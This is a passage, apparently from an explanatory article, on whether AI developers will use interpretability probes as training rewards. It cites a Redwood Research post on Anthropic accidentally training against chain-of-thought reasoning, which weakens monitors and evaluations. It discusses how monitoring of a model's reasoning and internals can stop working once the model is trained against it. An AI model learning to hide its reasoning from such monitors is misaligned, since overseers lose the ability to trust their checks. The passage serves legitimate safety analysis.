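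Nanda doubted that frontier developers would soon use probes in training, since their systems are complex and failures are expensive. Some readers disagreed, and one estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days. Smaller developers may adopt the practice first. In July 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company whose method Prasad and colleagues tested, announced a private trial of a training platform and showed it using probes as a reward.

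Developers who decide to keep a detector out of training can still end up training against it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how this happened with written reasoning, which Anthropic had meant to leave alone. Redwood Research warns that developers can accidentally put pressure on all sorts of properties they intended to hold out, and then trust evaluations that no longer work. A probe kept for testing could lose its value in the same way if, for example, someone used its scores to filter training data and didn't record having done so.
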